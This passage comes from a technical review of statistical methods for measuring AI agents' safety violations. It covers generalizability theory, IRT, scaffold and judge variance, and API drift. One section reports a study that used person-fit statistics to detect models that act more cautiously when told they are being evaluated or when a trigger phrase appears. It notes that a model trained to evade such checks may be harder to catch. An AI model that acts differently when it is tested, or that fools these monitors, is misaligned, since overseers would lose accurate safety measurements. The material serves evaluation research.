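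GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 account for about half of what remains. The other six models' violation rates were 10 to 17 points higher with a user's request than with only a target. GPT-5.4's rate hardly changed and GLM-5's fell, which no common multiplier could produce. GLM-5's figures need some care, though, because the benchmark excludes cases in which the agent took no action. When users asked for an illegally low wage, GLM-5 did nothing in 71% of cases and broke the rule in 57% of the others. Its violation rate there would be 17% if inaction counted as safe and 88% if it counted as a violation.

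### The same models on one kind of task at a time

The seeds only rerun the same cases, so they can't show whether the pattern would appear in other tasks. The table also pools five scenarios, which hides opposite effects: managing a portfolio, making a market in shares, advising clients and lending, setting wages, and running a sales platform. With only a performance target, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B broke the limit on risky investments in more than 90% of cases, but none of the eight models broke it when a user asked them to. The effect was reversed for the minimum wage, where users' requests led to violations in 44% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 25% with only a target. An agent may therefore seem more vulnerable to its own targets or to its users depending on how many cases of each kind the test contains.

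A model can be among the worst on one task and the best on another, even when both tasks test the same cause. The researchers also ran agents for 30 periods, with targets that got harder every ten. GPT-5.4 tied for the highest violation rate on investment limits, at 66.7%, but it never paid an illegal wage. Two testers who each used only one of these tasks to represent "task pressure" would have reached opposite conclusions.

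The benchmark reports separate rates for 17 kinds of task that appear under all three sources, so we can calculate G(shape) over kinds of task. In a balanced crossed design, the coefficient is one minus the mean square for the error that could distort the pattern divided by the mean square for the pattern itself. For shape, the mean squares are 242.6 for model×source×task and 474.5 for model×source, so G(shape) is 1 − 242.6/474.5 = 0.49. For level, they are 558.5 for model×task and 6,743.9 for models, which gives 0.92.

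| | Would it recur with new seeds? | Would it recur with new kinds of task? |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Above 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Shape | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The shape looked almost perfectly reliable over reruns, but it is only moderately reliable over tasks, with an estimated coefficient of 0.49. This means that about half of the variance in the measured shapes would carry over to another 17 kinds of task like these. A coefficient of 0.8 is projected to require about 70 kinds. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed errors, the 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 0 to 0.8. The estimate may also understate reliability over tasks, because some of the error comes from having only about 16 cases for each combination of task and source. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence available on shape in agents that act through tools. It suggests that these models differ in how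 they respond to the three sources, but that 17 kinds of task are too few to describe any one model's pattern with confidence.

### Changing the scaffold, the format and the instructions

All eight models in that benchmark used the same scaffold, whereas Gringras compared several. The October 2026 version of the study covers 60,112 scored responses from six models, in the versions available in February 2026. Its four benchmarks test social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. The models answered directly and in three scaffolds. The first let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and the second had another copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, "map-reduce", is the scaffold mentioned earlier that splits a question into parts and combines the answers.

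The tool loop and the critic each lowered measured safety by an average of 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points on average, but Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained slightly less than 1.

Some of the loss occurred because map-reduce usually removes the multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored them on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, while Llama 4 recovered none. In a separate experiment, five models answered the same 220 questions with and without answer options.

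| Test | With options | Without options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI facts (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. The size of the differences also varied between models. On sycophancy, removing the options raised Opus 4.6's score by 32.9 points and GPT-5.2's by only 2.9, and Opus replaced GPT-5.2 as the least sycophantic model. Testing in only one format would not have revealed that the ranking depended on format.

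Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's sycophancy score and raised Llama 4's, shrinking the gap between the two from 38 points to about 2. The average across all five models changed by only 0.4 points, so an engineer who looked only at that average would conclude that map-reduce was harmless, which would be badly wrong for Opus.

Wording can also affect some models more than others. Gringras gave six models 300 questions about social bias, using four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. Neutral instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Instructions to review the answer aggressively for bias reduced accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral Large 2, mostly because models said that the answer could not be determined when the passage contained it. This is a large agent×wording interaction. A tester who added such an instruction would find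 a weakness in Mistral that hardly appears under neutral wording.

### Why a low composite coefficient does not refute a profile

Gringras split the variance in the 60,112 responses as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model×benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold×benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model×scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

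The remainder is large because each response is either safe or unsafe, and questions within a benchmark differ in difficulty. Scaffolds contribute little on average because their effects on different benchmarks and models partly cancel. The interaction between model and benchmark is larger than the term for the model's overall level, so a single safety score would leave out much of what distinguishes these models.

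To see how reliable a single score would be, Gringras averaged the responses into 80 rates, one for each combination of five models, four scaffold configurations and four benchmarks. Gringras had to exclude Gemini 3 Pro because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions in its place. The generalizability coefficient for the combined score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Doubling the configurations to eight and tripling the benchmarks to twelve is projected to raise the coefficient to 0.51.

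The interval is so wide because it rests on five models. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini's other results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post from early 2026 about an earlier version of the study, put the estimate at 0.000 and concluded that no composite safety index of these benchmarks had any reliability, but that analysis still included the mislabelled Gemini records. The revised figures support Gringras's current, weaker conclusion that the data can't show whether a composite score is nearly useless or very good, so nobody should base a release decision on one.

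Models can have stable safety profiles even when the composite's coefficient is low, because the composite measures only level. The numerator of its coefficient is the variance between models' averages, and the model×benchmark interaction counts as error. In Gringras's analysis that interaction makes up 58.8% of the random variance and is the main reason the coefficient is low. But a large interaction is what we should expect if models have distinct profiles. Agents A and B in the invented table from the first section both had an average violation rate of 15%, so the composite coefficient for those two alone would be zero even if each agent's pattern recurred perfectly.

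We can also use the published variance shares to estimate roughly whether the pattern held when the scaffold changed. The model×benchmark term explains 1.9% of the variance with 14 degrees of freedom, and Gringras reports that the three-way interaction of model, scaffold and benchmark explains about 0.8% with 42. The coefficient for shape over scaffolds is then 1 − (0.8/42)/(1.9/14), or about 0.86. So the models' strengths and weaknesses across the four benchmarks were fairly stable on average, despite the large exception on sycophancy. This was a lenient test, however, because two of the three scaffolds left the questions intact.

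This result doesn't establish a profile either. The study has only one benchmark for each property, so the interaction may reflect peculiarities of the benchmarks rather than the properties. For example, a model could do badly on the sycophancy benchmark because of how its questions are laid out, yet do well on another test of sycophancy. Telling these explanations apart would require at least two independently written benchmarks per property. The results also concern answers to questions, and the four properties are not causes of violations in the sense used here, so a study of agents would need to repeat the analysis with actions.

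### Ranking agents and ranking models

The largest analysis of scaffolds in agents concerns capability, not safety. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 benchmarks in which agents browse websites, write code or serve customers. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Few models had been run in every scaffold, so they fitted a Bayesian log-odds model that could handle the missing combinations.

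They calculated reliability for two rankings. The first ranks complete agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. The second ranks the models themselves and is meant to hold in scaffolds that nobody has tried. Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. The coefficients differ on the same data because the scaffold's contribution counts as part of the agent in the first ranking and as error in the second.

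Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. The Online-Mind2Web estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 0.004 to 0.577, because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three. Scaffolds could also change which tasks an agent solved without changing its total. In the pooled data, there was an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model.

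Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web. This is because the model×scaffold term, like the agent×wording term in the earlier formula, doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows.

A safety result for one agent therefore shouldn't be stated as a claim about its model. Tests in one scaffold may reliably show that GPT-5.4 rarely follows planted instructions in that scaffold, but the general claim about GPT-5.4 needs evidence from several. Violation rates may be more or less sensitive to scaffolds than success rates are, and no comparably large study has made the same calculation for violations.

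The researchers' recommendation to spread a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks suits ranking models, but not measuring the shape of their profiles. They found that using nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient for ranking models from 0.44 to 0.75, because spreading the tasks averages out each model's advantage on particular benchmarks. Measuring shape requires keeping those differences and estimating them well. With a fixed number of tasks, covering more causes improves the estimate of an agent's level, but the estimate of its shape depends on having several task sets within each cause.

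### Judges and the limits of rerunning a test

The judge is another source of variation that reruns don't capture. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models repeatedly judge the safety of 141 chat responses under several wordings of the judging instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge added 12.4%. The wording's average effect accounted for under 0.5%, so a tester who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that wording didn't matter.

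Adding judges was the cheapest way to reduce the projected standard error. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and running everything eight times cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

These percentages describe error in an average score. A judge distorts profiles when it is stricter with one agent or cause than with others. Messing's analysis can't measure the size of this distortion because it doesn't separate out the interaction between judges and the models they judge. A tester can measure it by having every judge score the same episodes for every agent and cause, and including the judge as a condition in the variance calculation.

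Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether agents can complete tasks on the command line. The data cover 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six scaffolds. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Using those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were clearly different. When Messing added variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

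The model×scaffold component in that analysis had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. For the difference between two models, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, about 5 points. Two models tested in a single scaffold would therefore have to score nearly 10 points apart before a tester could be confident that one was better across scaffolds generally, however many tasks and reruns the test included.

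## Fitting a one-trait model and checking each agent against it

Item response theory (IRT), which testing organisations use for large exams such as the SAT, works with the individual entries of the response matrix rather than the average rates used in generalizability theory. It estimates how likely each agent is to behave safely on each item, and its basic form assumes that agents differ in one overall tendency. A tester can then look for agents whose behaviour this tendency doesn't explain, since they may have their own patterns of safe and unsafe behaviour.

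### From the response matrix to a curve

IRT gives each agent a number, θ, for its level on the latent trait. Here an entry of 1 means safe and 0 means a violation, the reverse of the earlier matrix, so that a higher θ means a safer agent. The most common version for safety data is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which an agent behaves safely half the time, so even fairly safe agents often commit violations on an item with a high b. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point.

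Suppose agent J has a trait level of 1 and agent K has a level of 0. One item contains a crude planted instruction (b = −1, a = 1), and another contains a subtle one (b = 0.5, a = 2). For J on the subtle item, a(θ − b) is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73.

| Agent | Crude instruction | Subtle instruction |
|---|---|---|
| J (θ = 1) | 88% safe | 73% safe |
| K (θ = 0) | 73% safe | 27% safe |

The agents differ by 15 percentage points on the crude item and by 46 on the subtle one, so the subtle item distinguishes between them much better.

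In practice the tester has only the responses and must estimate the model's parameters from them. Suppose a new agent resists the crude instruction and obeys the subtle one. The probability of this is 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 for an agent like J and 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 for an agent like K, so the responses are evidence for K's trait level over J's by more than two to one. Fitting the 2PL extends this comparison to the whole matrix, finding the trait levels, difficulties and discriminations that together best account for the entries.

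Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that an item's difficulty should depend on which models fail it as well as on its violation rate. If a new attack succeeds against 30% of the safest agents, and an old one against 30% of all agents, the new attack is harder to resist. Accounting for this when the matrix has gaps allows agents that took different items to receive trait estimates on one scale, provided that the 2PL is roughly right.

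The scale has no natural zero because adding the same constant to every trait level and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, as Land and Bikel (2026) note in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Testers usually set the average trait level to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. J's score of 1 then means J is one standard deviation safer than the average agent in the study, but J may still not be safe enough to use.

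Trait estimates can also separate agents whose raw scores are almost identical. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 2PL to six benchmarks, treating a safe response as a correct one. On one set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 language models scored above 95%, yet their trait estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That spread is less impressive than it looks, because the order at the very top can depend on a single answer. A model that gives one unsafe response in 1,000 scores 99.9%, and a model that gives two scores 99.8%.

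### Three assumptions that agents can break

The 2PL assumes that a single trait accounts for the differences between agents. It also assumes that every item's curve rises, so if agent J has a higher trait level than agent K, J must be more likely to behave safely on every item. Agents A and B in the first section's table can't both fit, because B was safer with planted instructions and A was safer with harmful requests. A one-trait model therefore represents the hypothesis that agents differ in level but have no distinctive shapes.

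Even if one trait is enough to explain the results, it may not be the one the tester meant to measure. An agent that ends its episodes early meets fewer attacks, as *RAISED* (2026) notes in work on planted instructions. So if some agents stop much earlier than others, the fitted trait will partly measure that difference.

An item's curve can also fall as the trait rises. Land and Bikel looked for items with falling curves in the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks of preferences and facts. Their four-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for the success rate of very able models. They fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, which implies that abler models are more likely to miss the reference answer. GPT-5.4 checked the 200 items that most favoured the zero ceiling and judged that 95% had wrong labels. Safety items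 can have falling curves for another reason. If safer agents also tend to be more capable, as in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, they may do worse on an instruction hidden in an attachment, because weaker agents can't open it. Testers should therefore read items with falling curves before deleting them.

The remaining assumption is that, among agents with the same trait level, behaviour on one item gives no information about behaviour on another. This lets a tester multiply probabilities, as in the calculation for J and K. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the assumption can fail even for models that remember nothing between items. For instance, the same agents may fail two items that share a template for a reason unrelated to the trait.

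Agent tests break this assumption more easily than question-and-answer tests do. Suppose a tester scores three things in one episode: whether the agent opened a private file, copied it and sent it. An agent that obeys the planted instruction fails all three. With the subtle item's figures, one violation favours K's trait level over J's by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7 to one. If the tester counts the episode as three independent violations, the ratio becomes 2.7³, or about 20 to one, although the agent made only one bad decision. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) raises the same concern about scoring several criteria from one written answer.

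Memory also links separate episodes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies violations caused by what an agent has stored from earlier work, and isolates them by comparing paired responses from the same underlying model. If an agent carries memory from one item to the next, the order of the items affects its score. The tester can clear the memory between items or, if the test is partly about memory, treat the whole sequence as one item.

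A standard check, Yen's Q3, takes the difference between each agent's actual and predicted result on every item, then correlates these differences across agents for each pair of items. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), only about 1% of item pairs on two multiple-choice capability benchmarks exceeded the usual warning level of 0.20. This result is reassuring for separate questions but is weak evidence about several checks on the same agent episode.

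### When too much and too little are both harmful

A rising curve can't describe a propensity that does harm when it is either too weak or too strong. An agent that is too reluctant to act without permission never pays the invoice, while one that is too willing sends money without authority. A rising curve for caution may still fit well if the tester scores only violations, but not if success means finishing the task safely.

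Romero-Alvarado and colleagues handle this by giving each item an acceptable band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ))

The first σ is small when the agent has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. The constant A makes the probability reach 1 in the middle of the band. The discrimination a′ increases for narrow bands so that the probability stays near one half at the band's limits. As u goes to infinity, the second σ approaches 1, leaving only the 2PL.

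For example, if the band runs from −1 to 1 and the basic discrimination is 1, an agent at 0 succeeds 100% of the time, one at 1 succeeds 57% of the time, and one at 2 or −2 succeeds 7% of the time. A 2PL curve with its difficulty at the lower limit would give the agent at 2 a 95% chance of success.

GPT-4.1 set the band for each item by applying a written rubric. One item offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The guaranteed $500 is the best choice, and the band runs from −1 to +3 on a scale where positive values mean avoiding risk. An agent with any level of caution can still choose correctly, but one with more than a mild taste for risk will gamble.

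Because the bands are fixed in advance, a tester can score one agent without testing any others, and adding agents later would not change its profile. The profile would, however, depend on how well GPT-4.1 had judged the bands. The method also fails when the items set only an upper or only a lower limit on the tendency. One fit gave an estimate of −13.68 with a standard error of 393.

Accounting for propensities improved predictions only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted which items each of 12 language models would get right on six benchmarks not designed to test these tendencies. They compared predictions based only on the items' ability demands with predictions that also used their propensity demands. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random success receives a higher predicted probability than a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding propensities raised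 AUC by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the fitting and by a negligible 0.0015 on benchmarks included in it. Nobody has yet shown that the bands improve predictions of what agents do with tools.

### Splitting an agent's trait between model and scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, write an agent's trait level as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part:

P(success) = σ(model's part + scaffold's part − task's difficulty)

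They fitted this formula to results from four coding benchmarks, so the trait is coding ability, not safety. The estimates were 3.33 for Claude Opus 4.6 (a model from early 2026), −0.71 for the scaffold Claude Code, and 0.77 for the scaffold ForgeCode. Tasks in GSO, a test of making software faster, had an average difficulty of 2.91. For a task of that difficulty, the formula gives Opus a 43% chance of success in Claude Code and 77% in ForgeCode.

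The split makes it possible to predict results for a combination of model and scaffold that has not been run, as long as each has appeared in other combinations. For such combinations in SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the predictions reached an AUC of 0.930. Using only each task's average success rate gave 0.852, and an ordinary IRT model fitted to data that included the results being predicted gave 0.949. Ge and colleagues also compared the models' estimated parts with estimates from runs in one fixed scaffold, and the two correlated at 0.974. Some of that agreement is expected because the two sets of estimates share data. The average model had been run in only about three scaffolds, including the fixed one.

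This is weaker evidence for adding the parts than it seems. When the researchers replaced the sum with either the larger part or the smaller one, AUC fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. Most of the predictive accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so AUC depends little on how the model and scaffold are combined. Hardy and colleagues used a more demanding test, whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes, and on some benchmarks the models mostly did not. Many of the scaffold estimates are also poor, since 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once, and those that appeared with a strong model tended to get high values.

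The sum has a more basic problem for safety, because it requires a scaffold to move every model's trait in the same direction. The map-reduce scaffold in Gringras's study made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, which no single scaffold value can reproduce. A tester who uses the split on violations should therefore add a term for each pairing of model and scaffold and check how large it is. This requires running most models in several scaffolds.

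### Fitting 192 chat models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of IRT to safety so far. It tested 192 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, on 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests. The other three test truthfulness, context-dependent harm, and the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. The models had no tools or scaffolds and gave one response to each item at temperature zero. Each benchmark's own judge scored the responses.

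The researchers dropped items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067, and fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark. Three factors described the eight sets of trait estimates better than one overall safety trait did. Because each model responded to each item only once, the researchers can't separate a model's lasting reaction to an item from chance.

They compared the 2PL with three alternatives on each benchmark. The one-parameter version gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter version adds a floor, and the four-parameter version also adds a ceiling. They chose between the models using likelihood-ratio tests of whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, and two criteria, AIC and BIC, which reward fit and penalise each extra parameter.

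| Version | Result compared with the 2PL |
|---|---|
| One-parameter | Worse by likelihood-ratio test and AIC on all eight; better by BIC on seven |
| Three-parameter | Better by AIC on HarmBench only; never better by BIC |
| Four-parameter | Never better by either criterion |

The floor may have helped on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, because a lenient judge sometimes passed responses that it should have failed. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter version fitted worse than the three-parameter version. This should be impossible, because the three-parameter version is a special case of the four-parameter one. The fitting procedure had failed to find the best solution, which can easily happen when estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from 170 models.

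Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 2PL because the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark. BIC favored equal discriminations, which they attribute to its heavy penalty of about 5 points per parameter for 170 models, compared with AIC's 2. They describe the penalty correctly, but it exists because extra parameters are unreliable in small samples, and their next test shows that this was a real risk.

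They randomly split the models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Only 28% remained on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. The highest estimates in any sample are partly due to luck. If an item happens to divide the models perfectly, with every model above some trait level safe and every model below it unsafe, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated discrimination grows without limit.

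The remedy was to add priors on the discriminations and difficulties. Priors pull extreme estimates towards typical values unless the data strongly support them. With priors, the items that looked most informative retained more of their apparent discrimination: 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, averaged over ten random splits. They still lost about a quarter to a third of it, even with far more models than most agent studies have.

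The one-parameter version is therefore the safer starting point when there are few agents. Sun and colleagues used it to estimate difficulties for 25 capability benchmarks, with 12 models on most benchmarks and 15 to 66 on those with agent tasks. For the benchmarks without agent tasks, they left out one model at a time, and the results suggested that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates. However, they had up to 32 runs of each item per model on those benchmarks and did not need to estimate a separate discrimination for each item.

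When item discriminations are reliable, a tester can shorten a test by picking the most informative items for an agent's current estimated level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered several benchmarks' rankings with about ten items per model, and Spagliardi and colleagues cut costs by at least 80% on benchmarks where they could reproduce the ranking closely. Such tests suit measurements of level, but they would be a poor way to look for shape because they leave out most of the items on which an agent might depart from the general pattern.

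### Finding agents that do not fit

After fitting a curve for every item, the tester can use a person-fit statistic to measure how surprising each agent's record is. To compute the most common one, l_z, the tester takes the logarithm of the record's probability at the agent's estimated trait level, subtracts the value expected at that level, and divides the result by the standard deviation.

Agent J from the earlier example has a trait level of 1. If J resists the crude instruction and obeys the subtle one, l_z is −0.6, which is unremarkable. If J obeys the crude instruction and resists the subtle one, l_z is −1.9. J's total score is the same in both cases, one violation in two items, so it doesn't distinguish them. An agent whose profile has an unusual shape should produce many surprising results like the second, because it will fail easy items for the causes it is weak against and pass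 hard items for the others.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z could detect models that change their behaviour during an evaluation. Their system prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied to every item, some only to the kind of harm the model handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers flagged any run whose l_z fell in the lowest 10% of values for ordinary models.

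This caught more than nine in ten of the runs in which the model had become cautious on only some items, but about a third of those in which it had become cautious on all of them, because such a model looks just like an ordinary model with a higher trait level. The result is encouraging for the study of profiles because l_z responded mainly to changes in the pattern rather than the level. But there were only about 30 runs of each type, and the prompts produced large, deliberate changes. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to evade the test may be harder to catch.

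A flag doesn't show which cause is responsible, and with this cutoff about one in ten ordinary agents will get one. Land and Bikel used a more informative method. They kept the item curves fixed and re-estimated each model's ability on each group of items, with a weak pull towards its overall ability. They then subtracted the model's average across groups from each estimate. Reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers, were above their own average on preference benchmarks and below it on factual ones, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units.

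The same calculation would work for violations grouped by cause, and would give a profile shape on the trait scale. Each cause would again need several task sets, and the tester would have to repeat the estimate on new items because every agent deviates somewhat by chance.

### Silent changes behind an API

A company that rents a model through an API, an online connection to the developer's or a host's servers, sees only the model's name and responses. Whoever runs the servers may change the model's weights, compress them or route requests to different hardware without changing the name. If that happens halfway through a study, the resulting profile will combine two systems.

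Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried two checks that need earlier results from the same model. The first estimates the trait again from 40 items and compares it with the old value. It caught 84% of the runs in which a prompt had made the model cautious everywhere, including many that l_z had missed. The two tests together caught at least 94% of runs of every type. However, the trait check can't detect a replacement model with the same trait level. Of the 8,911 possible pairs of models, 41 were too similar for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark.

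The second check, a response fingerprint, compares the model's answers item by item with its earlier ones. Those 41 closely matched pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total, although some of that disagreement must be due to chance. When the researchers collected new answers from 16 API listings, the fingerprints correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and indicated that two listings with different names probably led to the same model.

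One listing had apparently changed. Its scores on the truthfulness benchmark differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, while the researchers expected only 2.0% from resampling. That gap may overstate the change, because the median listing's scores differed on 25% of the benchmark's items when the researchers repeated the collection. The benchmark's judge applies a cutoff to a similarity score, so small changes in wording can turn a pass into a fail. On a benchmark with a steadier judge, the median was 2.8%.

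A tester can guard against such changes by keeping every raw response and rerunning a fixed set of items at the start and end of a study. The first reruns should be close together, to measure how much the agent's responses vary when nothing has changed. Agents will probably need more reruns than chat models, because a small early difference in a long episode can lead to a different ending. A post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* adds that future models and new settings will need their own item estimates, so testers should not apply the published curves for chat models to agents.

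## Testing how many traits the violations reflect

A one-trait model treats every departure from its curves as chance. But many agents may depart from the curves in the same way, for instance by resisting planted instructions better than their overall level predicts and giving in to deadlines more often. A second trait might then explain the violations better. Researchers can test this by fitting models with several traits, although a trait that improves the fit may still add nothing useful to an agent's profile.

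### From one trait to several

With two traits, each item has a separate discrimination for each trait, called a loading:

P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

The constant d sets how easy the item is. Let θ₁ be resistance to planted instructions and θ₂ be resistance to task pressure. Suppose agent A has θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1, agent B has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, and d = 1 for all three invented items.

| Item | Loadings | Agent A | Agent B |
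|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction in an invoice | 1.5 and 0 | 38% safe | 92% safe |
| Tight deadline | 0 and 1.5 | 92% safe | 38% safe |
| Planted instruction that offers a way to meet a deadline | 1 and 1 | 73% safe | 73% safe |

The model can now describe two agents with opposite weaknesses. On the third item, each agent's strength makes up for its weakness, because the formula adds the two traits. Adding them may be wrong for some violations. To resist a hidden instruction, an agent may need both to notice it and to know that it carries no authority. If the agent never notices the instruction, knowing which instructions carry authority won't help.

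Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe an alternative called a cognitive diagnostic model, which treats each skill as present or absent. In one version, an agent needs every skill that an item requires. An agent with all of them might act safely 95% of the time, allowing for occasional slips, while an agent that lacks any of them might act safely 20% of the time by luck, however many it lacks. Jo and Wilson argue that choosing such a formula means adopting a theory of what the test measures, and that testers should state that theory openly.

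### Exploratory and confirmatory models

In an exploratory model, every item can load on every trait, and the data determine the loadings. In a confirmatory model, the tester decides in advance which traits each item can load on, for example by letting planted-instruction items load only on θ₁.

Traits found by exploratory analysis have no fixed meaning, because different sets of traits can give exactly the same predictions. Suppose we replace the two traits above with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Agent A's levels change from −1 and 1 to 0 and 1.41. If we change the loadings to match, every probability in the table stays the same. But the first trait is now overall resistance to the two causes, and the second is how much better the agent resists pressure than planted instructions.

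Mathematicians call this a rotation because it turns the axes without moving the points. Reversing an axis makes no difference either, so a high score can mean safe or unsafe behavior. Analysts usually pick the rotation in which each item loads heavily on as few traits as possible. This makes the traits easier to name but is not evidence that they are the real ones.

Tying each item to a cause fixes the axes, so the correlation between traits can be estimated from the data. If resistance to planted instructions and resistance to pressure correlate at nearly 1, one trait is enough to describe both. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) applies a similar method to capability data. It fits one trait for each benchmark domain, then defines a general trait as the one closest on average to all of them. If causes were used instead of domains, the general trait would correspond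 to the level of an agent's safety profile, and departures from that trait would correspond to the profile's shape.

Exploratory models also need far more data. With 5,055 items, a four-trait model has about 25,000 parameters. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. It found that estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item estimates even for simpler models, when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Most agent studies test few language models, so a confirmatory model with a handful of causes is more realistic.

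### Choosing the number of traits

Adding a trait never makes a statistical model fit the same data worse, so testers need a rule for when to stop adding traits. The study of 192 chat models by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows how the usual rules work and can disagree. For the 134 chat models with complete data, the researchers asked how many underlying factors could explain the correlations between the trait estimates from the eight benchmarks.

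One approach is to examine eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each successive factor accounts for, with one score's variance counted as 1. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) gives the example of a basic skills test with six subscores. The largest eigenvalue was 4.3 out of a possible 6 and the others were all below 0.5, so the subscores measured largely the same thing.

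Random data also produce some fairly large eigenvalues, so parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the eigenvalue at the same rank in nearly all random datasets of the same size. Using 1,000 random datasets, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept three factors. A variant of the method kept two, but it tends to keep too few.

Fit indices compare the correlations a model implies with the observed ones. On one index, CFI, the usual minimum is 0.95. The two-factor model scored 0.88 and the three-factor model scored 0.97. On another index, RMSEA, no model met the usual standard for a close fit, regardless of its number of factors. The three-factor model could pass on CFI fairly easily, because it has 21 free parameters to reproduce only 28 correlations among the eight scores.

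A third approach is to predict new data. The researchers fitted exploratory models directly to the 5,055 items, leaving out a fifth of the language models each time, then calculated the probability of the omitted language models' responses under the fitted model. The second column of this table comes from the eight benchmark estimates, and the other two come from the items.

| Traits | Variance explained | Gain in held-out log-likelihood from the last trait added | BIC (lower is better) |
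|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | – | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69% | 14,718 | 570,869 |
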